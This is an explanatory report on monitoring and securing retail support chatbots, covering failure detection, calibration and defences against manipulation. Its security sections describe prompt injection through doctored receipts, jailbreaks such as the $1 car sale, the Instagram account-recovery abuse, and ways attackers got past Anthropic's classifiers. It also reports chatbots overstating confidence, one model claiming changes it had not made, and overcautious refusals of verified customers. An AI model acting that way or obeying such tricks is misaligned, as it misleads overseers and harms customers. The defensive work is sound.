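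**Repeated questions** suggest that the chatbot hasn't understood or hasn't helped. Software can detect them by comparing the characters in two messages, or by converting each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measuring how closely the lists match. The second method can recognise "Where's my refund?" and "I still haven't got my money" as similar. Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues (2024), in *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!*, studied 555 conversations with a commercial system that books appointments and directs callers. About 8% to 10% of the messages were repeats, compared with 2% to 4% in a comparable laboratory dataset. But people also repeat themselves when nothing is wrong, such as when a busy caller answers "no" to five proposed appointment times. Every detector in the study struggled with long negotiations of this kind.

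A chatbot conversation's length is one clue that it is going wrong. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), participants reported failure in 30% of conversations with follow-up messages and in 12% of those without. One of the failed conversations looked productive and received a positive rating, and only the participant's later note on the outcome showed that the answer hadn't worked.

**Frustration** is harder to detect than swearing. The company in Hernandez Caralt's study used a list of insults and angry words. Every conversation it flagged was frustrated, but it found only 1% of the frustrated conversations. A sentiment classifier that read whole conversations found 92% but raised many false alarms, partly because it mistook the system's own apologies for the customer's unhappiness. GPT-4o did much better, finding 96%, and about three-quarters of its flags were right. The three experts who labelled the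 conversations agreed only moderately, so no detector could match all of them.

A customer may be angry about a correct answer, such as a refusal to take back a kettle after two years. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) found some friction, including misunderstandings and unmet expectations, in 49.7% of about 250,000 conversations with Claude. At that rate, a retailer that called in a worker whenever friction occurred would need people for half its chats. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes how Alibaba's monitoring algorithm escalates chats when it detects frustration. The threshold for escalation matters a great deal in such a system.

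A customer's persistence can mislead a chatbot in a similar way. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) tested support chatbots on simulated customers. When the chatbots could refer people to staff, they handed over 31.2% of conversations with one type of customer who kept talking after the decision, compared with 3.8% for a neutral customer. Graders judged 152 of those 179 handovers to be wrong.

The content of a customer's complaint is often more useful than its tone. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, asked models to improve 1,000 replies that real users had criticised. A large model fixed the problem in 70% of cases without seeing the criticism and in 89% with it. For a small model, the figures were 26% and 53%. An automatic judge decided what counted as fixed, and it agreed only weakly with human checkers on this real-world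 data, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The gap also appeared in an experiment with deliberately planted errors, where the judge was much more reliable. If a customer writes "your website says 30 days", the retailer should check the website before measuring her annoyance.

**Lack of support in the company's records** is the signal most likely to have caught the Air Canada error. *GSAR* (2026) describes a common method that splits an answer into separate statements, uses a language model to check whether the retrieved documents support each one, and calculates the share that are supported. Suppose the refund chatbot writes that returns are free, that refunds go to the original card and that customers have 90 days. If the policy supports only the first two statements, the answer scores 2/3. Air Canada's chatbot contradicted a page that it linked to, so comparing its reply with that page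 could have stopped the reply before Moffatt saw it.

However, the check is only as reliable as the records it uses. If an out-of-date policy in the retailer's files says 90 days, a wrong answer of 90 days gets full marks. The score also gives every statement equal weight, so an answer with one false promise about money and nine harmless true statements can still score well. Simpler versions count shared words instead of judging meaning, so they give paraphrases lower scores. In *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026), a study of financial questions, faithful answers typically shared more words with their source than invented ones did, but a quarter of the faithful answers scored 0.15 or less, lower than most of the invented ones. A chatbot that explains a policy in plain language could therefore set off more alarms than one that copies it word for word.

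**Disagreement among repeated samples** can reveal that a chatbot is guessing. The software asks the model the same question several times with some randomness and compares the answers. Semantic entropy, a refined version of this method, first groups the answers by meaning, so "30 days" and "a month or so" need not count as disagreement. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) sets out the steps. The entropy is the sum of −*p* log *p* over all the groups, where *p* is each group's share of the probability. With logarithms to base 2, ten answers that all mean "30 days" give an entropy of 0. An even split between 30 and 90 days gives 1, and a split of six, three and one among three meanings gives about 1.3.

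The method requires several model runs per question, and as *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) points out, comparing samples misses errors that the model makes consistently. A chatbot that reads "90 days" in an old document will say 90 days every time. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this on factual questions with fairly small open models. When a model trained to follow instructions was confidently wrong, ten further samples reproduced the identical false answer in 68.4% of cases. Semantic entropy ranked a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one only 51% of the time on these models, barely better than chance, compared with 78% on the same families of models before that training.

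**Low estimated confidence** can be detected from the probabilities a language model assigns to tokens, the small pieces of text it writes in. Huang and colleagues multiply the probabilities of all *n* tokens and take the *n*th root. This average can hide a low probability for the one token that matters. If a 20-token sentence contains 19 tokens at 99% and the number of days at 40%, its overall confidence is still about 95%. Many commercial providers don't reveal token probabilities, so developers often ask the model how sure it is.

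These signals also tend to arrive late. *When Evidence is Sparse* (Baidya, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used three language models to rate every turn of failed customer-support chats. They rated only 4.7% of turns as highly relevant to the failure, and the first of these came on average 73% of the way through the chat. A small monitor, trained on past chats using only whether each one had succeeded, predicted the outcome with up to 81% accuracy and was over a thousand times cheaper to run than asking GPT-5.2 at every turn. An operator can set the monitor to warn earlier and accept more mistakes, which makes sense if the chatbot is about to pay out money.

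### How far to trust a chatbot's confidence

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Suppose the refund chatbot gives 1,000 answers at 90% confidence, and the retailer sends only answers below 80% to a worker. All 1,000 answers reach customers without a worker seeing them. If the chatbot is calibrated, about 100 of them are wrong. If it is right only 70% of the time, 300 are wrong.

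The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. Researchers group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. For example, a chatbot might give 600 answers at 90% confidence and get 75% of them right, a gap of 15 points, and give 400 answers at 60% confidence and get 60% right, which leaves no gap. The weighted average is 9 points, or an error of 0.09.

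To find mistakes, the retailer needs the chatbot's confidence to be lower on wrong answers than on right ones, in addition to being well calibrated. A chatbot that is right 79% of the time and reports 79% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the retailer decide which answers a worker should read.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, on questions from trivia to logic. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were underconfident on easy questions and most overconfident on hard ones. In the hardest version of one test, which asked for a person's age at death to within a year, they stated 34.2% confidence when their true chance of being right was 9.6%. This is a problem for a retailer because the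 chatbot overstates its confidence most in the unusual cases that most need a worker.

Some later models do much better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and someone who guesses among four options and states 25% confidence each time scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the single human volunteer. Five models did worse than the guesser, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. A company would presumably choose a small, fast model like this to keep a support chatbot cheap.

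Models are worse at judging their own success on longer tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three AI agents attempt 100 programming tasks, then asked the same underlying models to review the results.

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

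Telling the reviewer to look for bugs cut the share of failed attempts that still received at least 70% confidence from 72% to 45%. For the GPT model, however, the instruction lowered confidence in good and bad work almost equally, so the reviewer was no better at telling them apart. Checking halfway through didn't help much either, because two of the three models usually became less confident as they worked, whether or not they were heading for failure. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found similar overconfidence in GPT-5.1 on five sets of agent tasks, with calibration errors between 0.24 and 0.66.

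Chatbots' overconfidence comes partly from training. Huang and colleagues compared five models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On the same 22,267 questions, the number of wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence rose 10- to 35-fold. The chat format also contributes. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that models gave up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user. A developer can use this by presenting the chatbot's draft as if the user had written it and asking the chatbot how likely it is to be right.

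Models appear to have better information about their errors than they report. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' internal activity contained a well-calibrated estimate of their accuracy, but their stated confidence largely failed to reflect it. Adjusting the internal activity brought stated confidence closer to the estimate, but a retailer that rents a model through the internet normally can't do that. Providers could also train models for calibration. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) found that rewarding a small agent for confidence that matched its eventual results gave a usable early warning of which tasks it would fail. It was less clear that the agent could tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

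Stronger models have since replaced most of the models tested, and none of the tests involved a shop's returns policy. A retailer can measure its own chatbot's calibration by having staff mark a few hundred past answers as right or wrong and comparing the results with the confidence the chatbot gave at the time.

### Watching many conversations

A fault that looks normal in each chat may still show up in figures collected across many chats. Potts and Sudhof say that product teams generally monitor completion rates, response times and satisfaction scores. Jerry and colleagues would also track the share of cases sent to a reviewer and repeated overrides of the same kind. Little published evidence seems to exist on how well such monitoring works for chatbots, although the statistics behind it are familiar from other industries.

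Monitoring starts with a baseline, which is the normal level of each figure and how much it normally varies. Suppose the retailer has 10,000 chats a day and 2% of them, or 200, lead to a complaint. Chance alone would typically move that number by about 14 either way (one standard deviation). An alert at 242 complaints, three standard deviations above normal, would rarely go off by chance. In practice, weekends, sales and late deliveries add variation, so the retailer should compare a Monday in December with other busy Mondays.

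A new fault that causes 10 extra complaints a day would not stand out in this total, but it would if the retailer counted complaints by topic. If 300 of the daily chats concern return deadlines and normally produce six complaints, a rise to 16 is about four standard deviations above normal. Cursor's support team could have looked for a similar jump in messages about logouts, which would have pointed to the bug even while Sam was giving users a false explanation.

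Which metric a retailer monitors matters as much as the threshold it sets. If its chatbot starts telling customers that they have 90 days to return a kettle when the limit is 30, they will be pleased, and complaints may even fall at first. A retailer that watches only satisfaction scores would mistake the fault for an improvement. The error appears later, in a rise in refund requests after day 30 or in angry messages from people whose requests the returns department refused.

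Sampled audits can find problems that customers never report. Staff read a random selection of chats and compare the answers with the policy and with what happened afterwards. The selection has to include chats that no detector flagged, or the retailer never learns what its detectors miss. Finding rare faults takes large samples. If one chat in 1,000 is faulty, a random sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing no faulty chats, and staff would have to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one. It therefore makes sense to take extra samples from the riskiest chats, such as those that end in a refund, alongside a smaller random sample of all chats.

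Language models can do some of this reading, but they miss some of the same problems the chatbot misses. Don-Yehiya and colleagues studied real cases in which a large model could fix a reply only after being given the user's criticism. An automatic judge preferred the fixed reply to the unfixed one just 34% of the time. Potts and Sudhof note that their labelling worked partly because the labelling model was much more capable than the chatbots it assessed. A company whose chatbot runs on one of the strongest models doesn't have a much stronger one to check it with.

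When the retailer updates the model, the instructions or the policy documents, it should compare the old and new versions directly. Before release, it can put the same few hundred questions to both versions and have someone read every answer that changed in substance. After release, it can send a random share of customers to the new version while the rest stay with the old one. This is fairer than comparing this week with last week, because a sale or a postal strike could explain the difference. The retailer still has to wait for enough chats. If complaints rise from 2% to 2.5%, the increase is hard to distinguish from chance with 1,000 chats on each version (20 complaints against 25) but fairly convincing with 10,000 (200 against 250).

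### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that 1,000 of the retailer's 1,000,000 chats in a year are faulty, and that its detector catches 95% of the faulty chats and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The detector flags 950 faulty chats and misses 50. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 chats that are not faulty, so only 8.7% of its 10,940 flags are correct. A worker who spends three minutes on each flag would need about 547 hours to review them all.

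The false alarms outnumber the correct flags because sound chats are so much more common than faulty ones. The share of chats that are faulty is called the base rate. If the retailer ran the same detector on 10,000 chats of which 1,000 were faulty, perhaps because an update had just broken the chatbot's answers about returns, it would get 950 correct flags and 90 false ones, so 91% of the flags would be correct. A detector is therefore more useful when the retailer runs it on chats that already look risky. The base rate affects filters that look for manipulation in the same way.

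A second check on the flagged chats can help a lot, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first. The table assumes that the second check also catches 95% of the faulty chats that reach it.

| Checks | Faulty chats flagged | Sound chats flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| Second check wrongly flags 1% of the sound chats it receives | about 903 | about 100 | 90% |
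| Second check wrongly flags half of them | about 903 | 4,995 | 15% |

The middle row holds only if the two checks make independent errors. The last row shows what might happen if the retailer asked a similar language model the same question twice, since whatever confused it the first time will often confuse it again. A better second check would use different evidence. For instance, if the first detector reacts to a customer's frustration, the second could compare the chatbot's answer with the returns policy. Adding a second check also means missing about 47 more faults, because it wrongly clears some of the chats that the first one caught.

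Real detectors can be much worse than the one in the example. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested a model trained to spot answers that the supplied documents didn't support. When the model reasoned in writing before deciding, it caught 82.9% of these answers and wrongly flagged 17.3% of the sound ones. At the retailer's base rate, that would mean 829 correct flags and nearly 173,000 false ones. When the researchers tightened the threshold until the model wrongly flagged only 1% of sound answers, it caught 35.4% of the unsupported ones. This was partly because the written reasoning pushed the model towards near-certainty even when it was wrong. Detectors that answered directly were generally less accurate overall but caught more at the strict threshold, and averaging the two kinds of score recovered much of the benefit of each.

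## Limiting what users can gain by manipulating a chatbot

Two detectors together catch more accidental errors than one, but a customer trying to cheat can change his story until it passes both. A retailer should therefore assume that someone will eventually talk its chatbot into breaking a rule, and limit what that person can gain. The limits the retailer needs depend on what the person wants.

### What manipulative users want

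Some users want a refund or discount they don't deserve. For *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 29 merchants and platform workers, who described customers using image generators to add mould to a durian or cracks to a shoe. One merchant found that someone had used the same photo to claim compensation from four shops. Chinese platforms often refund cheap or perishable goods without asking for them back, so the photo may be the only evidence anyone sees.

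Other users want prohibited content, such as instructions for making a weapon, and the language model behind a shop's chatbot may be able to supply it. Security researchers call a message that gets a model to break its safety rules a jailbreak. A jailbreak that produces such content costs the retailer little money but could seriously harm people outside the conversation.

A third aim is to get another customer's data or account. Starting on 17 April 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts through an AI support tool that Meta provided for account recovery. Many simply asked the chatbot to link their own email address to someone else's account and then reset the password, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta says 20000 Instagram accounts hacked via AI tool abuse*. Meta discovered the breach on 31 May. The Maine Attorney General lists 20,225 people as affected.

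Finally, some users only want the chatbot to say something embarrassing. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, a user in 2023 got the chatbot of a California car dealership, Chevrolet of Watsonville, to agree to sell him a 2024 Tahoe for $1 and to call the offer legally binding. The dealership honoured none of the chatbot's offers, according to DailyAI's *Chevy dealer's chatbot tricked into selling car for $1*, and the company that supplied the chatbot shut it down on that dealer's site. Gizmodo Australia considered it obvious that the offer wasn't binding. The user had dictated the promise himself, whereas Moffatt honestly relied on Air Canada's wrong answer. The dealer's main loss was a few days of ridicule, because the chatbot had no ability to complete a sale.

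An attacker can pursue any of these aims through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the chatbot reads. The language model receives this material as text alongside the retailer's own instructions, and it can't reliably distinguish text it should obey from text it should only read. The attacker may upload a doctored receipt or get an honest customer to forward one without knowing what it contains.

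*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tested the reverse situation, in which 17 models bargained with companies on behalf of customers and the companies' side applied the pressure. Injected instructions made the models break their customers' limits 16 percentage points more often. Urgency raised the rate by only one point, and claims of authority made no difference. One small model gave away its customer's passport number and home address in response to a message that imitated an automated compliance check.

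### How often manipulation works

The evidence on customer service chatbots is recent, and results vary widely between tests. Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, tested five models on 100 manipulative messages across ten kinds of service and had two other models judge the first replies. The attacks worked about 56% of the time on an airline's chatbot, 28% on a hotel's, and between 13% and 17% on a bank's, a car dealer's and a shopping hotline's. They worked least often on Claude Opus 4.1 (6.5%) and most often on DeepSeek v3.2 (26.5%). With so few messages for each service, the airline result may be due more to the particular messages used than to the airline setting. The models also had no tools, so a successful attack could get them to promise a payment but not to make one.

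*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a more realistic test that simulates a shop with a customer database and 33 tools. Another language model played the customer. It didn't know the shop's policy, but it had a prepared story and changed its tactics when the chatbot resisted. In one scenario, the customer tries to get a refund put on a new gift card and sent to an outside email address without the required approval. The policy allows a refund to a gift card already on his account, and an honest customer asks for that in a separate test.

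| Model | Improvised attack | Prepared attack | Prepared attack after an honest request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 29% | 47% | 64% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 23% | 48% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17% | 42% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12% | 28% | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22% | 36% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20% | 34% | 51% |

The percentages are failure rates, and they include cases where the customer didn't get the money. A chatbot also failed if it resisted the trick but then didn't complete a permitted alternative the customer asked for, perhaps because it still treated him as dishonest.

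The most worrying results are in the last column, where the customer made an unrelated, legitimate request, such as naming someone to collect an order, before beginning the attack. Failures rose by 17 points on average. Length alone doesn't seem to explain this, because two of the models failed much less often in conversations that were about as long but didn't start with a legitimate request. Sending two of the models the full policy again just before the attack didn't help.

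Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) got a far more reassuring result in *Correction or Manipulation?*. Their support agents were allowed to change a customer's email address only if a system message confirmed that the customer had passed verification. Simulated users pressed for the change by claiming authority, citing sources, saying that others agreed with them or repeating the demand. Five of the seven models, including GPT-6 Luna, never made the change in the 960 conversations each had without valid verification, and they acted on at least 98% of verified requests. The smallest model, Ministral 3B, made unauthorised changes in 58 of 672 conversations, 45 of them after a claim of authority.

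The difference probably lies in what the chatbot had to decide. In the email test, the decision depended on a single fact from the company's system, which nothing the user wrote could change. In the simulated shop, the chatbot had to apply a long policy to a changing story. Basta and colleagues' users also followed a script, which made them easier to resist. Even so, the contrast suggests a retailer should turn as many of its rules as possible into facts its systems can look up.

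### Filtering what goes in and what comes out

The filters on a chatbot's input and output are often classifiers, models that sort text into categories such as allowed and forbidden. The best-documented examples come from Anthropic, which makes Claude. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), its researchers listed allowed and harmful kinds of content, used language models to generate training examples from that list, and trained one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. The output classifier checked each reply as the model wrote it.

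*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor to Constitutional Classifiers. It reports that the original system added 23% to the computing needed and had a refusal rate of 0.38% on real traffic. The paper also identifies two ways around the original. Attackers could scatter a forbidden request among harmless material, or get the model to answer in coded language that looked innocent to a classifier that hadn't seen the question. Such tricks can make the model much less useful to the attacker. One of them cut Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74% to 32%.

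The new system evaluates the question and the answer together, in two stages. First, every exchange is scored by a probe, a simple calculation on the language model's internal activity. This takes almost no extra computation because the model already produces that activity when it writes its reply. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. The combination works better than either check alone because the two make fairly different mistakes.

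Anthropic paid people to attack each version. In the table, an attack counts as a serious breach if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

| Version | Computing cost of the safeguard (older design = 100) | Serious breaches per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 19 | 0.073% |
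| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, then a larger one | 28 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 5 | 0.050% |

In about 1,700 hours of attacks, the last version had one serious breach, and no attack got detailed answers to all eight questions. A single breach is too little data to show that this version is safer than the two above it. In a separate test on about 7,000 recorded exchanges, roughly 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe alone, at a setting that refused 0.1% of ordinary chats.

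The fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% overstates the improvement, because Anthropic's updated version of the older design refused only 0.073%. But the 0.05% includes attacks that the system was right to refuse, so the rate of wrongful refusals must be lower. At that lower rate, a retailer's chatbot would refuse fewer than 500 honest messages out of a million messages received. The drop in cost is more impressive. If the older design added about 23% to the cost of running the model, the new one adds less than 1%.

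These results apply to weapons questions, where a classifier can recognise the forbidden material once it is given the whole exchange. A false refund claim can use exactly the same words as a true one, so a classifier cannot determine from "My kettle arrived cracked" whether the kettle was cracked. The retailer can use classifiers against prohibited content and crude tricks, but it needs other defences to protect its money.

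### Why a refund cap holds when persuasion works

The easiest way to limit refunds is to write the limit into the chatbot's instructions. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested this approach on a range of company rules. Written rules reduced the violation rate in risky cases from 95.3% to 40.7%, with individual models ranging from 25% to 85%. A customer can still argue with a written rule, because the model has to interpret it.

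A cap in the payment system limits refunds even when a customer deceives the chatbot. Suppose a man convinces the chatbot that his $40 kettle ruined his kitchen and that a manager promised him $1,000. The model can only send the payment system a request to refund $1,000 on order 4417. The payment system looks up the order, finds that he paid $40 and has had no refund, and rejects any amount above $40. It doesn't use his story to set the limit, so a more convincing story wouldn't get him more money.

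A cap on refunds works only if the model can't supply the facts that the payment system checks. If the refund request has a "manager approved" box and the model fills it in, a customer can get around the cap by persuading the model that a manager approved. The payment system should read the approval from the company's records and the customer's identity from the login. A cap also doesn't stop the chatbot from promising a $1,000 refund in writing, so the retailer should have ordinary code compare any amount in a reply with what the payment system would allow.

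Caps make the worst case easy to calculate. If the chatbot can refund at most $50 per account each month without a worker's approval, a cheat who persuades it every time gets $50 a month. With 200 accounts he gets $10,000, so the retailer also needs a limit across all customers, such as $2,000 a day. But a cheat who uses up the daily limit delays refunds for everyone else.

### Checking other actions against company records

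The same approach works for more than refunds. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) built a monitor outside the language model, on the assumption that the model may attempt anything. The monitor records every message, tool call and result, and which of them could have influenced which. Before each action, it checks the record against a set of rules. One rule blocks any email that goes to an outside address and depends on both an untrusted document and sensitive data. A retailer with that rule could block an outside email prompted by a hidden instruction in a forged receipt without having to recognise the instruction, because the email would draw on both the receipt and another customer's records.

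Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee holds only if every action passes through the monitor, the recorded facts are accurate, and the rules match what the company intends. The last condition is hard to meet because companies write their policies in ordinary language, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats reliably translating such policies into exact rules as an unsolved problem. A company can easily write "Refund customers who received faulty goods," but its records don't show whether a customer's kettle arrived cracked.

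The Instagram breach shows what happens when the code outside the chatbot is wrong. According to CyberInsider's *Meta notifies 20000 Instagram users whose accounts were hijacked*, Meta said the recovery tool had worked as intended and blamed a bug in a separate part of the code. The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20000 accounts* explains that the system sent password reset links to unverified email addresses. A more cautious chatbot might have refused some of the attackers, but the reliable fix was to check the address. Paganini's *Instagram Account Hijacks Expose the Security Risks of AI-Powered Support* reports that the attackers admitted their method largely failed against accounts with multi-factor authentication, which asks for further proof such as a texted code.

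Hashemi Rad and colleagues compared two defences in their simulated shop: ordinary code that checked each proposed change against the database, and a second language model that read the whole conversation and the policy before allowing a change. Without either defence, the six chatbots failed in 39% of prepared attacks on average. The code reduced this to 31% and the second model to 30%.

The code was much better for honest customers, however. The researchers also used a score that gave a chatbot credit only if it both refused the cheat and served honest customers with similar requests. The code raised this score for all six chatbots, by 8.6 points on average. The second model raised it by only 2 points and slightly lowered it for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It would be sensible to write code for every rule that can be checked against the records, and to save the second model for violations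 that appear only in the conversation, such as when a man mentions that the account belongs to his sister.

### Rate limits, account history and referral

Rate limits restrict how often someone can try to manipulate a chatbot. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 14% in three attempts and 64% in 20. Real attempts aren't independent, because a cheat learns from each refusal, so the limit probably matters more than these figures suggest. The limit should apply to each order as well as each account, because a banned user can return with a new account. A platform worker told Zhang and colleagues about attackers who registered many accounts using grey-market phone numbers.

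Account history lets the retailer treat customers differently before anyone reads their claims. One merchant in the Chinese interviews said a normal account's first few refund requests go straight through. A platform worker said his platform basically approves claims of up to 20 yuan, about $3, and accepts the loss. Accounts with unusually frequent refunds go to manual review. However, a patient cheat can build up a good record first. Good behaviour within a single conversation should count for even less, given how much an honest first request helped the attackers in the simulated shop.

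The remaining cases go to a person. One platform worker thought that software generally shouldn't settle claims in which the customer keeps the goods. Another consults two colleagues before deciding claims for expensive items. Staff look for damage that makes no physical sense, such as a plastic phone case that has snapped neatly in the middle. They also ask for a video or a photo from another angle, because image generators struggle to keep an object consistent. This check is becoming less effective as the generators improve.

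### When users game the staff

Sometimes users manipulate a chatbot to reach a person, because support workers can make exceptions. The tests in *PersonaChatBench* showed that continuing to talk after a decision can be enough. Feigning distress is a stronger version of the same tactic. Zhang and colleagues heard of claimants who threatened suicide when their fake evidence failed, and of others who threatened bad reviews or complaints to the authorities. Merchants often paid because resisting would have cost more than the refund. Chatbots have a similar weakness. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that even capable models often offered compensation too early in simulated complaints and were poor at gathering the facts.

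A worker can't reliably tell feigned distress from real distress in a few lines of text, and a wrong guess could be fatal. The retailer should get help to anyone who seems to be in danger and decide the kettle refund separately, under the usual rules. Pretending to be in distress then won't help a customer get a refund, and customers who are in danger won't have to settle the dispute before they get help.

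Cheats can also overwhelm reviewers with alerts from fake accounts. At three minutes each, 2,000 alerts take 100 hours to review, and staff rushing to clear the queue may miss a real theft. The worst response is to pay claims automatically once the queue gets too long, because that rewards whoever filled it. Holding the payments is safer, though honest customers then have to wait. Grouping alerts that share a photo, address or payment card lets one worker settle hundreds of them together, and can also reveal the fraud. One platform worker told Zhang and colleagues that the number of identical flaws became apparent only when staff summarised the cases at the end.

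Other cheats deceive staff directly. Some have forged chat records to show that a merchant had already agreed to a refund. Others have persuaded merchants to refund them through a private messaging app, then claimed again on the platform, which had no record of the first payment. Some have waited for the platform to pay the refund, posted the return, and immediately had the carrier send the parcel back to them. To guard against this, staff should check the original chat log instead of accepting a screenshot, make every payment through one system, and release large refunds only after someone has opened the parcel. The refund cap should also apply to staff, with exceptions only when a second worker agrees, because cheats who can't get the money through the chatbot will try to get it through a new employee.

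### Honest customers under suspicion

Cheats are rare enough that even a good detector flags more honest customers than dishonest ones. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) includes a test case about a fictional customer, Diana Foster, who has sent back 15 of her 30 orders. A simple fraud rule would flag her, but her order history shows that every return was an exchange for a larger size and that she has brought the shop $5,879.84 in net revenue. She needs advice on sizing, and accusing her of fraud could drive her away.

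A demand for proof can be just as misleading. Merchants told Zhang and colleagues that customers usually decline to make a video. A dishonest customer may refuse because he has no broken kettle to film, but an honest one may have already thrown hers away or decided that $40 isn't worth the trouble. Platform workers admitted that a mark on someone's account can outweigh the evidence in the case. If the mark was a mistake, each claim refused because of it makes the next refusal look more justified.

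Overcautious chatbots do similar harm. In Basta and colleagues' test, Ministral 8B refused half of the customers who had passed verification, and in another 20% of conversations with verified customers it reported a change that it hadn't made. A retailer that measured only successful attacks would still have rated it highly, because it made unauthorised changes in only 1.3% of conversations.

Trusting customers is often cheaper than checking their claims. Suppose that 5% of refund claims are false, that a review costs $5, and that the reviewer catches every false claim. Reviewing a $40 claim saves only $2 on average, so the retailer should pay it without review. Reviewing a $900 claim saves $45, which is well worth the $5. But the share of false claims could rise if cheats learn that small claims go unchecked. For $40 claims, reviews save more than they cost once more than one claim in eight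 is false, so the retailer should keep auditing a random sample to see how close the share is to that level.

Companies may also be tempted to blame manipulation whenever a chatbot's answer is expensive. In June 2026 a car dealer revoked a chatbot's offer to buy back a vehicle because it considered the offer too generous, although Hughes (2026), in *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, thought it reasonable. Before a retailer withdraws a promise on the grounds that a customer tricked its chatbot, a worker should be able to point to the messages that tricked it, and if there are none, the mistake is the retailer's.

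## Handing a conversation to a person

Escalation is the decision to refer a conversation or action to a person, and a handoff is the transfer of a live conversation from the chatbot to a human agent. For the customer with the cracked kettle, a handoff works if she soon reaches someone who knows what she has already said and can pay her $40. It can fail at several points before then. A large experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba suggests that a handoff may also come too late to do much good.

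Some replies look like handoffs but leave the customer to find a person herself. *SCOPE* (2026), a paper on turning written policies into automatic checks, includes a test for this. A reply passes if it transfers the customer, opens a ticket for a human specialist, tells her that a human agent will contact her, or gives her a direct link to a live chat with one. Giving her a phone number, an email address or a link to the general support page isn't enough. The test covers only the chatbot's reply, so a reply that opens a ticket would pass even if nobody ever read the ticket.

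### The trigger and the queue

Fin, a support chatbot sold by Intercom, chooses among three options: transfer the customer to a person now, ask whether she would like a person, or continue the conversation itself. *To escalate, or not to escalate, that is the question* (Yarullin, 2025) explains that Fin bases this choice on the conversation so far and on rules that each business writes, such as transferring anyone who is angry about a bill. Asking is a good option in doubtful cases because an unnecessary question takes the customer a few seconds, while an unnecessary transfer takes up a worker's time.

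Intercom first used a large language model to decide when to hand a conversation to a person, then trained a smaller model on four million examples to decide faster. The small model handles about 90% of cases, and a large one handles the rest, which are mostly very long or complex. In a randomised comparison with the old system, the new one resolved more conversations and decided half a second sooner. Yarullin reports that the small model is more than 98% accurate on the cases it handles, but if only 2% of messages called for a person, a model that never escalated would also be right 98% of the time. Yarullin writes that adjusting the thresholds reduced missed escalations but doesn't say how many remain.

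A trigger can also fire without transferring the customer to a person. In Copilot Studio, a Microsoft tool for building chatbots, typing "talk to agent" starts a standard escalation routine that, by default, only displays a simple message. For the transfer to work, the developer has to add a transfer step and connect the chatbot to the software that human agents use.

Companies sometimes deliberately make it harder to trigger a handoff. *Effectiveness of conversational script optimization by intelligent consultation robots* describes an automated service for vaccination clinics whose designers removed the prompts that offered a transfer to a person. The share of enquiries that the system answered by itself rose significantly. But people could now reach staff only by asking outright or after three repeated queries, and some may have given up before then, according to the paper. A company that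 measured only the automated share would count those people as successes.

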